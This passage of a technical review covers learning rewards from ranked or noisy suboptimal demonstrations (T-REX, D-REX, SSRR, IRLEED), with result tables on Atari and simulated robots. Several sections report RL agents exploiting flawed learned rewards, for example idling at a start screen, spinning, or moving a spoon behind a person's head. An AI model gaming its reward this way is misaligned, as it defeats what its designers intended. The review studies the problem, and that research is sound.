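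T-REX scored higher than Ibarz and colleagues' agents on Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, and lower on the other four games both were tested on. T-REX used much worse demonstrations and at most 66 comparisons, while the other method used thousands.

### Running robots

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on three simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, which have two legs, one leg and four legs respectively. Each robot's task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The demonstrations again came from a PPO agent in training. To vary their quality, the researchers grouped them into overlapping sets called stages. For HalfCheetah, stage 1 holds the 9 worst runs, stage 2 the 12 worst and stage 3 the 24 worst.

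The agent's reward was the average output of five reward networks, minus the benchmark's usual penalty for joint effort. An agent trained on the penalty alone did not move forward. The table shows the distance travelled. The T-REX figures are averages over five PPO runs.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | Cloning from observation | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
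| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

Agents trained with PPO on the true reward travelled 199 on HalfCheetah, 15.9 on Hopper and 182 on Ant. With nine very poor demonstrations, T-REX's Hopper agent travelled almost as far as the one trained on the true reward. The worst HalfCheetah demonstrations show a robot crawling, and the agent trained on them learned to crawl faster. T-REX produced a near-optimal HalfCheetah gait only with the stage 3 demonstrations.

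Ant is the exception. With the stage 2 demonstrations, T-REX covered a distance of 7.3, while the best demonstration covered 54.6. The predicted returns correlated less well with the true returns on Ant than on the other robots, even for runs from stage 1.

### Rankings with mistakes

All the results so far, except the column for ranking by time, used a perfect ranking. To test how much T-REX depends on this, Brown and colleagues swapped adjacent demonstrations in the stage 1 Hopper ranking until a chosen share of the pairs was in the wrong order. T-REX tolerated up to about 15 per cent of wrong pairs, and its performance declined gradually beyond that.

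For a more realistic test, Brown and colleagues showed pairs of Atari demonstrations side by side to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with a short description of each game's goal. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority vote decided the ranking. The researchers removed pairs without a clear majority, leaving 54 to 59 per game. In seven of the games, the majority agreed with the true score on 63 to 88 per cent of the pairs. In Enduro, which the researchers leave out of the range they report, it agreed on 59 per cent.

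T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games. Its score fell from 587 to 0.03 on Enduro and to −13 on Pong, and stayed near zero on Hero. Label accuracy alone does not predict the outcome. On Beam Rider, with 63 per cent of the labels correct, T-REX scored 3,457, slightly more than with a perfect ranking, yet it did poorly on Pong with 80 per cent correct. Its score on Q*bert doubled to 66,082, but worse labels are unlikely to have caused this. The score on this game more probably depends on how well PPO happens to exploit a trick such as the one with Coily.

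Brown and colleagues expected these labels to be worse than labels from the demonstrators themselves, because the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random.

T-REX can also work without a human ranking if the demonstrator is still learning. Brown and colleagues ranked the robot demonstrations by when the PPO agent produced them, assuming that later runs are better. The results were comparable to those from the true ranking on most stages. According to the paper's text, agents trained this way beat cloning and GAIL everywhere except on Ant stage 2, but GAIL's reported score is also higher on Hopper stage 3, at 12.6 to 11.2.

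Human play is harder for T-REX to learn from than the play of a half-trained agent. With twelve novice demonstrations per game, ranked by true score, T-REX scored 6,869 on Q*bert (the best novice scored 875), 1,092 on Space Invaders (470) and 20,000 on Video Pinball (4,210). On Ms Pacman it scored 551, below the novice average of 818, and on Montezuma's Revenge it scored 0. Like Hero, both games require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several objectives. *SPLASH!* (2025), which proposes a method for long adversarial tasks, still lists Hero and Montezuma's Revenge as games on which T-REX performs poorly.

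### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

The training loss measures only whether the reward ranks trajectories correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a reward can rank new trajectories almost perfectly and still train a useless policy. Daniel Brown, the first author of the T-REX paper, co-wrote this study.

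The researchers used three main tasks: Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and two in which a simulated robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they produced 324 trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert's play, and used the true reward to label the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a reward network on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories. They also trained an agent on the learned reward, which they kept fixed.

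| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned return of the first policy | Learned return of the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 | 124 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learned reward gives the bad policy a higher return than the good one. The fault is therefore in the reward, which reinforcement learning did optimize. Under the bad policies, the Reacher arm folds up and spins, and the feeding robot moves the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head.

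In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. In front of the face, both shrink as the spoon nears the mouth. Behind the head, the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves away, so the reward keeps rising. Test trajectories that also approach from the front cannot expose this error.

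Tien and colleagues traced the failures to several causes:

- Irrelevant inputs can mislead the network. In the Reacher data, fast rotation went slightly more often with a high reward, and this was enough to make the agent spin. As Tien and colleagues removed such inputs, performance rose almost in a straight line.
- Wrong labels do more damage than the test accuracy suggests. A simulated labeller who chose according to the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 made fewer than 3 per cent of the labels wrong in one setting, and performance still dropped sharply. Some rewards with 99.5 per cent accuracy trained worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent.
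- Missing inputs matter too. In one set of feeding runs, success fell from 97 to 4 per cent when the reward network received no information about where the food went. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without that information.
- Some rewards depend on a combination of inputs that the network fails to discover. Itch scratching requires contact, movement and limited force all at once. Performance improved greatly after Tien and colleagues added an input that said whether the robot had scratched.

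Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised success on the feeding task from 6 to 60 per cent but hardly helped with the other two tasks. Larger reward networks did not reliably help.

These results are a reason for caution about T-REX's tolerance of 15 per cent wrong pairs, which Brown and colleagues measured on a single robot whose goal is to go forward. They are also relevant to the blanked-out displays, which hid Seaquest's oxygen meter from the T-REX reward network. Players use the meter to decide when to surface, so its absence may be one reason for the small gain on that game, though nobody has tested this.

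The two papers agree on HalfCheetah, which both tested. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, with 7,140 or more pairs, the learned reward no longer ranked the policy trained on it far above the better policy. They attribute this to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. The same explanation fits much of the Atari table. More speed is always better in HalfCheetah, and more missing bricks are always better in Breakout, so a reward that extends the trend in the demonstrations remains right. In the feeding task, the trend reverses at the mouth, so a reward that extends it becomes wrong.

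Brown and colleagues' extrapolation test is stricter than Tien and colleagues' accuracy test because it includes runs better than any demonstration. But those runs were good by the true score, and a learned reward can rank good play correctly while overvaluing strange behaviour that nobody recorded. McKinney and colleagues therefore call for more tests in which a new policy trains from scratch on the learned reward. T-REX's own experiments all do this, but such tests are limited as a practical safeguard because the experimenters needed the true reward to recognise failures such as the one in Hero.

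### Attempts at a remedy

Tien and colleagues tried two fixes. They first penalized the agent for straying from the kind of states in the training data, using a second network to estimate how far it had strayed. The agent learned to exploit that network as well, so performance got worse. In a second experiment, which they describe as preliminary, they collected new comparisons during training, as Ibarz and colleagues had done on Atari. After 50 rounds, the policy was still poor even though the reward still had a low test error.

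A different way to keep the agent near the data has worked better. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) combines a T-REX reward with offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on stored recordings without letting it act in the environment. The learned reward labels every recorded step, and the policy then maximises its estimated return minus the squared difference between its action and the recorded one. This penalty compares actions directly, so it doesn't rely on a second network whose errors the policy could exploit.

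They tested the method on twelve sets of recordings from HalfCheetah, Hopper and a two-legged walker. It performed about as well as the same algorithm trained with the true reward. Their headline comparison puts it slightly ahead, but uses whichever share of ranked trajectories worked best on each set. With the same share on every set, its total score is between 960 and 987, depending on the share, compared with 992 for the true reward and 583 for behavioural cloning. Of the four shares tested, ranking all the trajectories gave the lowest total, and ranking only 5 per cent worked about as well. The rankings came from the true returns, so the experiment does not test how the method handles mistakes in human rankings. In a 3D video game, the method scored 34.5, but this is little evidence of its value because cloning scored 33.8 and the true reward 34.4.

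Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) respond to Tien and colleagues in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* by asking the labeller to give a reason for their preference. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot has to pick up the larger of two cubes, which is always red during training. A reward network trained on comparisons of images chose correctly in 83 per cent of new pairs with the same colours but only 17 per cent with the colours swapped, so it had learned to reward picking up the red cube.

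Their method adds a sentence to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger", and a language model turns it into a vector. The program splits its description of each trajectory into a part that lies along this vector and a remainder. Training uses the first part to explain the preference and penalises any difference between the two trajectories' remainders. With the colours swapped, accuracy rose to 71 per cent after training on two tasks and 96 per cent after four.

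Part of that gain came from the variety of the tasks. The larger cube was blue in two of the four tasks, and training on all four without reasons already raised accuracy to 53 per cent. The reasons came from a program that always named the right feature, which people may not do. In a version that used positions and velocities instead of images, the method kept most of its advantage when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason.

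Rewards can also be learned from ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) have people sort individual trajectories into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The program draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises the squared difference between each trajectory's predicted rank and its assigned class. In a study with eight participants, who used between four and twelve classes, the method produced better agents on Reacher and Hopper than an earlier method for learning from ratings. The main experiments do not compare it with T-REX.

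Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly those that put the classes in the right order, so the true reward is among them. This does not rule out the problem that Tien and colleagues found, because a reward that is also higher when the spoon is behind the head can order the recorded trajectories just as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives a related counterexample, a small dataset on which every reward that minimizes the T-REX loss leads to a poor policy.

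Recent work on robots supports Brown and colleagues' decision to learn from bad demonstrations as well as good ones. They argued that ranked failures teach the network what to avoid in parts of the environment that a good player never visits. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three general-purpose reward models that score videos of robots carrying out an instruction. The models had been trained on few or no real failures. They agreed with human evaluators on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told not to touch, and all three models kept giving it high rewards.

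Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to one model's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference, but videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8 per cent on the simple tasks. When the examples also included a reward for each moment of the video, accuracy on the hardest tasks rose by about 10 per cent.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) repeats the objection that a fixed reward can fail when the agent reaches states outside the demonstrations, and adds that T-REX depends on experts to rank the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues had already removed the need for expert rankings with D-REX, a follow-up method that generates its own ranked demonstrations by adding noise to a policy copied from demonstrations.

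## Producing rankings by adding noise to a copied policy (D-REX)

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copied policy's actions. A copy that presses random buttons half the time should play worse than one that does so a quarter of the time, so D-REX ranks the resulting games by noise level, without using their scores.

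On Atari, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Behavioural cloning turns ten unranked demonstrations into a policy. This step needs the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX does not.
2. The program plays games with the clone, but at each step it picks a random action with probability ε. It plays 20 games at each of five noise levels, with ε at 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
3. It ranks each game above every game with more noise, and treats games with the same noise as equals.
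4. A reward network trains on 40,000 pairs of clips from these games, with T-REX's ranking loss and its rule about when clips may start.
5. PPO trains a new agent on the frozen reward for 50 million frames.

In Breakout, which has four actions, a clone with ε at 0.5 still takes its preferred action 62.5 per cent of the time, because a quarter of its random picks match it.

The network learns to reward whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases. Anything that appears equally often at every noise level is probably irrelevant to the goal. The only assumption D-REX makes about skill is that the clone plays better than random. D-REX trains one clone on all the demonstrations, so it doesn't distinguish good demonstrators from bad ones. It therefore suits demonstrations of similar quality, which people find hard to rank.

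In the Atari experiments, the lowest noise level is above zero because a clone with no randomness can get stuck, for example by never firing a new ball in Breakout. Brown and colleagues also added four runs in which the player does nothing for 500 steps, and ranked them last. Without these runs, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some agents stayed at the start screen to collect it. The added runs therefore supply information about games that is not in the demonstrations.

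### Evidence that noise makes play worse

Brown and colleagues checked their assumption on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, with partly trained PPO agents as demonstrators. As they added noise to each clone, its average true score fell almost steadily from about the demonstrator's level to that of random play. These scores are averages over 20 games, or five runs for the robots, so individual pairs can still be in the wrong order. T-REX tolerated about 15 per cent of pairs being in the wrong order on Hopper, so some of these errors are acceptable. On the robots, the researchers also discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3.

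They support the assumption with a counting argument. Suppose the clone picks the best action with probability q in every state, and there are n actions. The noisy clone then makes a mistake with probability

(1 − ε)(1 − q) + ε(n − 1)/n.

Suppose the clone picks the best of n actions with probability q, and noise replaces its choice with a uniformly random action with probability ε. With q = 0.6 and n = 4, the probability of taking an action other than the best is 0.40 without noise, 0.575 at ε = 0.5 and 0.75 at ε = 1. This probability rises with ε whenever q is greater than 1/n, meaning the clone picks the best action more often than chance would.

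The argument counts mistakes without considering how serious each one is, and it treats the states as independent of one another. These simplifications matter for the stuck Breakout clone, which plays better with a little noise because the noise makes it fire the ball.

### When the learner is sure to beat the demonstrator

The paper also gives a condition under which any method that learns a reward is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrations. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The condition is

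J* − J_D > d + 2E/(1 − γ).

J* is the return of the optimal policy and J_D the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward, so the left side is how much the demonstrator could improve. On the right, E is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. It is doubled because the learned reward may overvalue the states that the new policy visits and undervalue those that the optimal policy visits. Dividing by 1 − γ sums the error over all future steps, with discounting. The last term, d, is the largest difference in any single feature count between the optimal policy and the learned one.

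The right side limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimum. If the demonstrator falls short by more than that, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator. With γ at 0.99 and an error of at most 0.01 per state, the error term is 2. If d is 3, the guarantee covers any demonstrator who is more than 5 points below the optimum.

The guarantee's condition is easiest to meet when the demonstrator is poor, provided that poor demonstrations do not also make the learned reward less accurate. The condition is of little use as a practical check because it depends on the true reward and the optimal policy, which the learner doesn't have. The learner may still beat the demonstrator when the condition fails.

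### Rewards that explain only the expert

The theory uses rankings to reduce the error E. A reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still be badly wrong about other policies, as Brown and colleagues prove.

Suppose a player chooses once among three actions, which are truly worth 10, 9 and −1,000. The expert picks the first. A learned reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the others explains this choice perfectly, but it treats the second and third as equally bad. This only matters if the rules change and the first action stops working, because a learner with this reward would then have no reason to avoid the loss of 1,000. A ranking of all three actions would show that the second is better than the third, but not by how much.

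The same idea can be put geometrically. If the reward is w·φ(s), each candidate reward is a point w, and limiting the length of w to 1 confines the candidates to a ball. A preference for trajectory i over trajectory j requires

w·(Φ_i − Φ_j) > 0,

where Φ_i and Φ_j are the two trajectories' discounted feature totals. This half-space constraint slices the ball through its centre and discards one side. Brown and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the volume that remains after all the slices. An optimal policy supplies one slice for every other policy it beats. A complete ranking of policies supplies all of those slices and more, so it can never leave more ambiguity.

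Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) strengthened this result in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. They studied machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the true reward chooses examples to show a learner. They proved that, with unlimited and error-free data, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than optimal demonstrations do. A demonstration shows that an optimal trajectory is at least as good as any other from the same starting state, while comparisons can also order two bad trajectories. The proof assumes that at least one such ordering does not already follow from the demonstrations.

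With few examples, however, optimal demonstrations are more informative than comparisons. In a small grid world with two features, demonstrations left less ambiguity about the reward than the same number of comparisons for every number tested from 1 to 20, and comparisons came close only from about 15. One optimal demonstration implies many constraints, because in each state the chosen action must be at least as good as every alternative. D-REX cannot use these constraints because its demonstrators are not optimal.

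### How much seven comparisons remove

Brown and colleagues also estimate how fast comparisons reduce ambiguity. If each random half-space removes half of the remaining wrong rewards, k half-spaces leave a fraction 2^−k. Six leave 1.6 per cent and seven leave 0.8 per cent, so removing 99 per cent takes seven.

The proof assumes that every wrong reward conflicts with the same number of possible comparisons, but a reward close to the true one agrees with it on most comparisons and is hard to rule out. With two features, the ball is a disc, and k slices with random directions and correct labels leave an average of 1/(k + 1) of it. Seven slices leave an eighth, and it takes 99 slices to remove 99 per cent. Even the second slice removes a smaller share than the first, on average, because when it cuts the remaining wedge unevenly, the true reward is more likely to lie in the larger piece. With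 a great many features, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so each of the first few slices removes about half of what remains.

Rankings produced by adding noise are even further from random constraints. In D-REX, every comparison of two noisy games is between the clone at one noise level and the same clone at a higher one. The 100 Atari games form 4,000 ranked pairs, but the average feature counts at the five noise levels follow a single path from the clone's behaviour to random behaviour. Many of the constraints therefore point in similar directions and rule out much the same reward functions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that random constraints are infeasible to collect, and present noise as a practical substitute.

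Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, identify two more limits. Noise changes the outcome only if it occurs at an important moment, and it has little effect while a robot is idle. Some behavior is also worse than random, and noise may never produce it. For example, a simulated HalfCheetah robot that moves at random stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backwards scores lower.

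### Results on nine tasks

The Atari games are the same as in the T-REX experiments, except that Hero is left out. The table gives true scores. For the learned policies, each figure is the best of three training runs, averaged over 20 trials. The last column shows the scores of a PPO agent that received a reward of +1 for every step it survived, which Brown and colleagues tested only on Atari.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL | +1 per step |
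|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 248 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
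| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong. On Hopper it scored less than GAIL, and its scores varied widely, with a mean of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574. In most games, its worst score was higher than the demonstrator's worst. On Breakout, for example, its worst score was 62, compared with 17 for the demonstrator. Its worst score was lower than the demonstrator's only on Pong.

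On the seven Atari games used to test both methods, T-REX scored higher on four and D-REX on three, although D-REX had better demonstrations in every game. A ranking based on true scores probably contains information that a ranking produced by adding noise lacks.

### A reward for staying alive

On Atari, D-REX uses the same sigmoid function as T-REX, so its rewards are always positive. Comparison with the +1 agent tests whether positive rewards alone could explain the results.

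The +1 agent also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, without using any demonstrations. On Q*bert, where D-REX exploited the same loophole as T-REX, the +1 agent reached three quarters of D-REX's score. So outscoring the demonstrator in these games is weak evidence that a method has inferred the goal.

Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence. A player in either game can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, so the +1 agent scored close to zero, while D-REX beat the best demonstration. D-REX's ranking has do-nothing runs at the bottom, which train the network to give this behaviour low reward. These runs may explain part of the difference, but they cannot explain all of it. In Seaquest, the frame with the lowest predicted reward comes just before a shark hits the submarine, which suggests that the network had learned something about danger.

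The robot tasks need a similar test. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) note that if a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, any positive constant reward predicts the true return almost perfectly, because the robot can't stand still or hop backwards and has to hop forward to stay up. They turned off this early ending in their own Hopper and Ant experiments.

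### The failure on Pong

On Pong, the demonstrator won by an average of 3.7 points and the clone by 8.6, but the D-REX agent lost by 9.5. It did worse than the agent rewarded only for surviving, and Brown and colleagues do not explain why.

A possible reason is T-REX's timing rule, which never lets the clip from the better game start earlier than the clip from the worse one. *SPLASH!* argues that this rule assumes a player's position only improves as a game goes on. Suppose two noisy players both lose badly. The rule can pair the end of the less noisy game, when the player is far behind, with the start of the noisier one, when the score is still level. The network then learns to rate being far behind above being level.

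The *SPLASH!* experiments used capture-the-flag between teams of simulated boats. The D-REX reward barely changed when either team captured a flag. The paper's proposed method compares whole games, discards pairs whose noise ranking contradicts the score, and pushes the reward at the end of a lost game below the reward at the start. Its reward tracked both gains and losses. However, the method had access to the score, which D-REX does not use. The boats in the real-world trials also followed the cloned policy, so the experiments do not show that the new reward can train a good player.

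### Fitting the noise curve

Chen and colleagues object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores the distances between them. They consider three runs with increasing noise and returns r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the ranking loss is lowest when

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2.

Suppose D-REX ranks three runs, one with no noise, one with some noise and one with pure noise. If the first and last have predicted returns of 10 and 0, the loss is lowest when the middle run has a return of 5, whether its noise level is 50 per cent or 1 per cent. In practice the effect should be milder, because the network assigns rewards to states, and a run with 1 per cent noise passes through nearly the same states as a run with none.

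To see how noise really affects performance, Chen and colleagues added it to fully trained agents on five Atari games and five robot tasks. In many cases the score stayed high at first, dropped steeply and then levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve,

g(ε) = c/(1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀,

where c sets the height of the drop, x₀ its position, k its steepness and direction, and y₀ the vertical offset. The curve explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2 per cent under D-REX's implicit assumption.

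Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), has to estimate this curve without the true reward. It first runs adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a policy and a rough initial reward. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward, and fits the S-curve to those scores. Next, it trains a new reward network, using squared error, to match each run's total reward to the curve's height at that run's noise level. For a clip of a run, the target is reduced in proportion to the clip's length, which suits running robots better than games where points come in bursts. Finally, SSRR trains a policy on the new reward with reinforcement learning.

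The rough reward can be unreliable on behaviour that differs from the current policy's, because adversarial IRL trains it mainly on that policy's behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore added noise to the policy during the adversarial training as well, so that the reward network was also trained on worse behaviour.

The next table compares the two methods. The first three columns of numbers are true scores. The last three are correlations between learned and true returns, averaged over five data sets. They show the effect of training with D-REX's ranking loss on SSRR's noisy runs instead of those from a clone.

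| Robot | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR | Correlation, D-REX on cloned runs | Correlation, D-REX on SSRR's runs | Correlation, SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

SSRR scored 76 to 110 per cent higher than D-REX. On Hopper, most of the gain in correlation with the true reward came from better noisy runs, since SSRR's loss also failed on noisy runs of the cloned policy, with a correlation of −0.05. On Ant, the gain came from the new loss. For both methods, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of the five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which a user without the true reward could not do.

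They also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. Its successful strokes returned the ball 32 per cent faster than the demonstrations and with 14 per cent more downward acceleration, which they used to measure spin. The arm succeeded on 75 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent after adversarial IRL alone.

### Whether the shape of the curve matters

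In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), including D-REX co-inventor Scott Niekum, tested which steps of SSRR were necessary. When they skipped the noise curve and trained the new reward directly on the rough reward's scores, the Hopper agent did no better than the demonstrations, and the HalfCheetah agent did much worse. SSRR therefore needs some link between noise and reward.

The results do not show that an S-shaped curve works best. On Hopper, agents averaged 1,917 points with the S-curve, 2,447 with a straight line and 2,529 with an exponential curve. On HalfCheetah, the S-curve had the highest average of the fitted curves, but its three runs scored 1,727, 2,419 and −699, so the order of the averages means little. Curves that Cui and colleagues chose by hand worked at least as well on HalfCheetah. The best of these was a straight line, which averaged 4,947 points, compared with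 3,376 for a hand-picked S-curve.

This weakens the original criticism of D-REX. The midpoint result implies that D-REX's loss favours a straight line when noise levels are evenly spaced, so the wrong curve is unlikely to be the main reason D-REX fell behind on HalfCheetah. Cui and colleagues suspect that both methods work because they force the reward to fall as noise rises. They also caution that both of their tasks reward running faster, which is easy to extrapolate.

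In a 2021 follow-up, Chen and colleagues replaced the noise with three other ways of producing worse policies. They gave adversarial IRL fewer demonstrations, smaller networks or a penalty that pushed the policy's weights towards zero. On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty led to a final score of 8,022, compared with 2,853 from noise. On Ant, all three alternatives scored below 1,000, worse than the average demonstration, while noise reached 3,944. They concluded that probably no single way of degrading a policy suits every task.

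## Estimating or bounding each demonstrator's skill

T-REX needs a ranking of the demonstrations, and D-REX generates its own ranking only after training a single policy to imitate all the demonstrators. Neither method suits a robotics team with recordings from twenty operators of unknown skill. But if the team knows which operator made each recording, it can estimate each operator's skill together with the reward.

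### One noise level per person

In *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020) developed an early method of this kind. They assume that every demonstrator intends the optimal action but carries it out with random error. If the intended action is a set of joint forces a, demonstrator k applies the forces a plus Gaussian noise with covariance C_k, so a smaller C_k means smaller errors. The program fits the reward function and every C_k jointly, and trains a policy on the reward with reinforcement learning. While fitting the reward, it samples more examples from the demonstrators with the lowest estimated noise.

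On four simulated robots with ten demonstrators each, this method did better overall than GAIL, adversarial IRL and other methods that treat all demonstrators alike, though most of the others did about as well on the humanoid. The estimated noise was close to the true noise, but less so for the worst demonstrators. The demonstrators in these tests had Gaussian noise, as the method assumes. In a lunar-landing game, where the researchers disturbed the parameters of a good policy instead of its actions, the method still beat GAIL. It also did well on crowdsourced recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm. Tangkaratt and colleagues did not test it on Atari.

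Noise around the right action can describe a clumsy demonstrator, but not one who aims at the wrong thing.

### Adding a bias to each person's reward

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, deal with both kinds of imperfection. Their method, IRLEED, which they first released in 2024, gives demonstrator i a bias b_i and an inverse temperature β_i. If the true reward is w·φ(s, a), the demonstrator behaves as if it were

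r_i(s, a) = (w + b_i)·φ(s, a),

and chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, with β_i in place of β and Q_i(s, a) in place of Q*(s, a). Q_i(s, a) is the value of an action under the demonstrator's own reward, allowing for the fact that later choices will be noisy too. A Breakout player who overrates staying near the left wall has a bias, and one whose hand slips has a low β.

The program looks for the w, b_i and β_i that make the recorded actions most probable:

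1. It computes the policy π_i that the model predicts for each demonstrator under the current estimates.
2. It subtracts the feature counts of π_i from those of the demonstrator's recordings. Call the difference G_i.
3. It moves the shared reward w in the direction of Σ β_i G_i, so demonstrators with a higher β have more influence.
4. It moves each bias b_i in the direction of β_i G_i, which brings the model of that one person closer to their recordings.
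5. It changes β_i in proportion to (w + b_i)·G_i. If the recordings earn more than the model's policy under the demonstrator's own reward, β_i rises. If they earn less, it falls.

The program repeats these steps until the estimates converge, then trains a policy on w without the demonstrators' biases. In their grid-world experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani updated w until it converged, then updated the biases and β values, and ran this cycle twice.

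The data determine only the sum w + b_i, so many divisions between shared reward and bias fit equally well. Suppose one demonstrator values action A 3 points above action B, and another values it 1 point above. This could be a shared gap of 2 with biases of +1 and −1, or a shared gap of 0 with biases of +3 and +1, which would mean that the two have no common goal. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among the best-fitting solutions but is not the only one, and they acknowledge that the basic loss does not prevent a shared reward of zero.

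The larger experiments address this by adding a penalty on the squared size of the biases. In the example, the penalty favours a shared gap of 2, the average of 3 and 1. This works if people's biases point in different directions, but a mistake that everyone makes ends up in the shared reward, because putting it there gives the smallest penalty.

### Results, including two Atari games

In a grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani compared IRLEED with maximum-entropy IRL, which fits one noisy demonstrator to all the recordings. They prove that if every demonstrator contributes the same number of recordings, the policy learned by maximum-entropy IRL earns exactly the demonstrators' average return. IRLEED scored 30 per cent higher than this baseline on average across 121 combinations of noise and bias, each with five demonstrators. It helped most when the demonstrators had strong biases and acted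 on them consistently. In one case, they visited a corner of the grid too often, and maximum-entropy IRL inferred a high reward for that corner while IRLEED did not. Beliaev and Pedarsani generated these demonstrators from IRLEED's own model, with random biases that averaged zero, so the conditions suited the method.

In a lunar lander simulation with three noisy and biased demonstrators, IRLEED reached 1.28 times the best demonstrator's score. Inverse soft-Q learning, the method Beliaev and Pedarsani built IRLEED on, reached 0.68 times that score. With three clean demonstrators, the two methods scored about the same.

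The Atari test combined recordings of a well-trained agent with recordings of skilled human players from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset. All the methods learned from these recordings without playing the game. ILEED, an earlier version, copies actions and estimates expertise without inferring a reward. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Game and recordings | Average demonstration | ILEED | Inverse soft-Q learning | IRLEED |
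|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, agent | 1,285 | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, human | 1,801 | 110 | 179 | 123 |
| Space Invaders, both | 1,543 | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Q*bert, agent | 14,760 | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Q*bert, human | 17,340 | 0 | 809 | 1,087 |
| Q*bert, both | 16,050 | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

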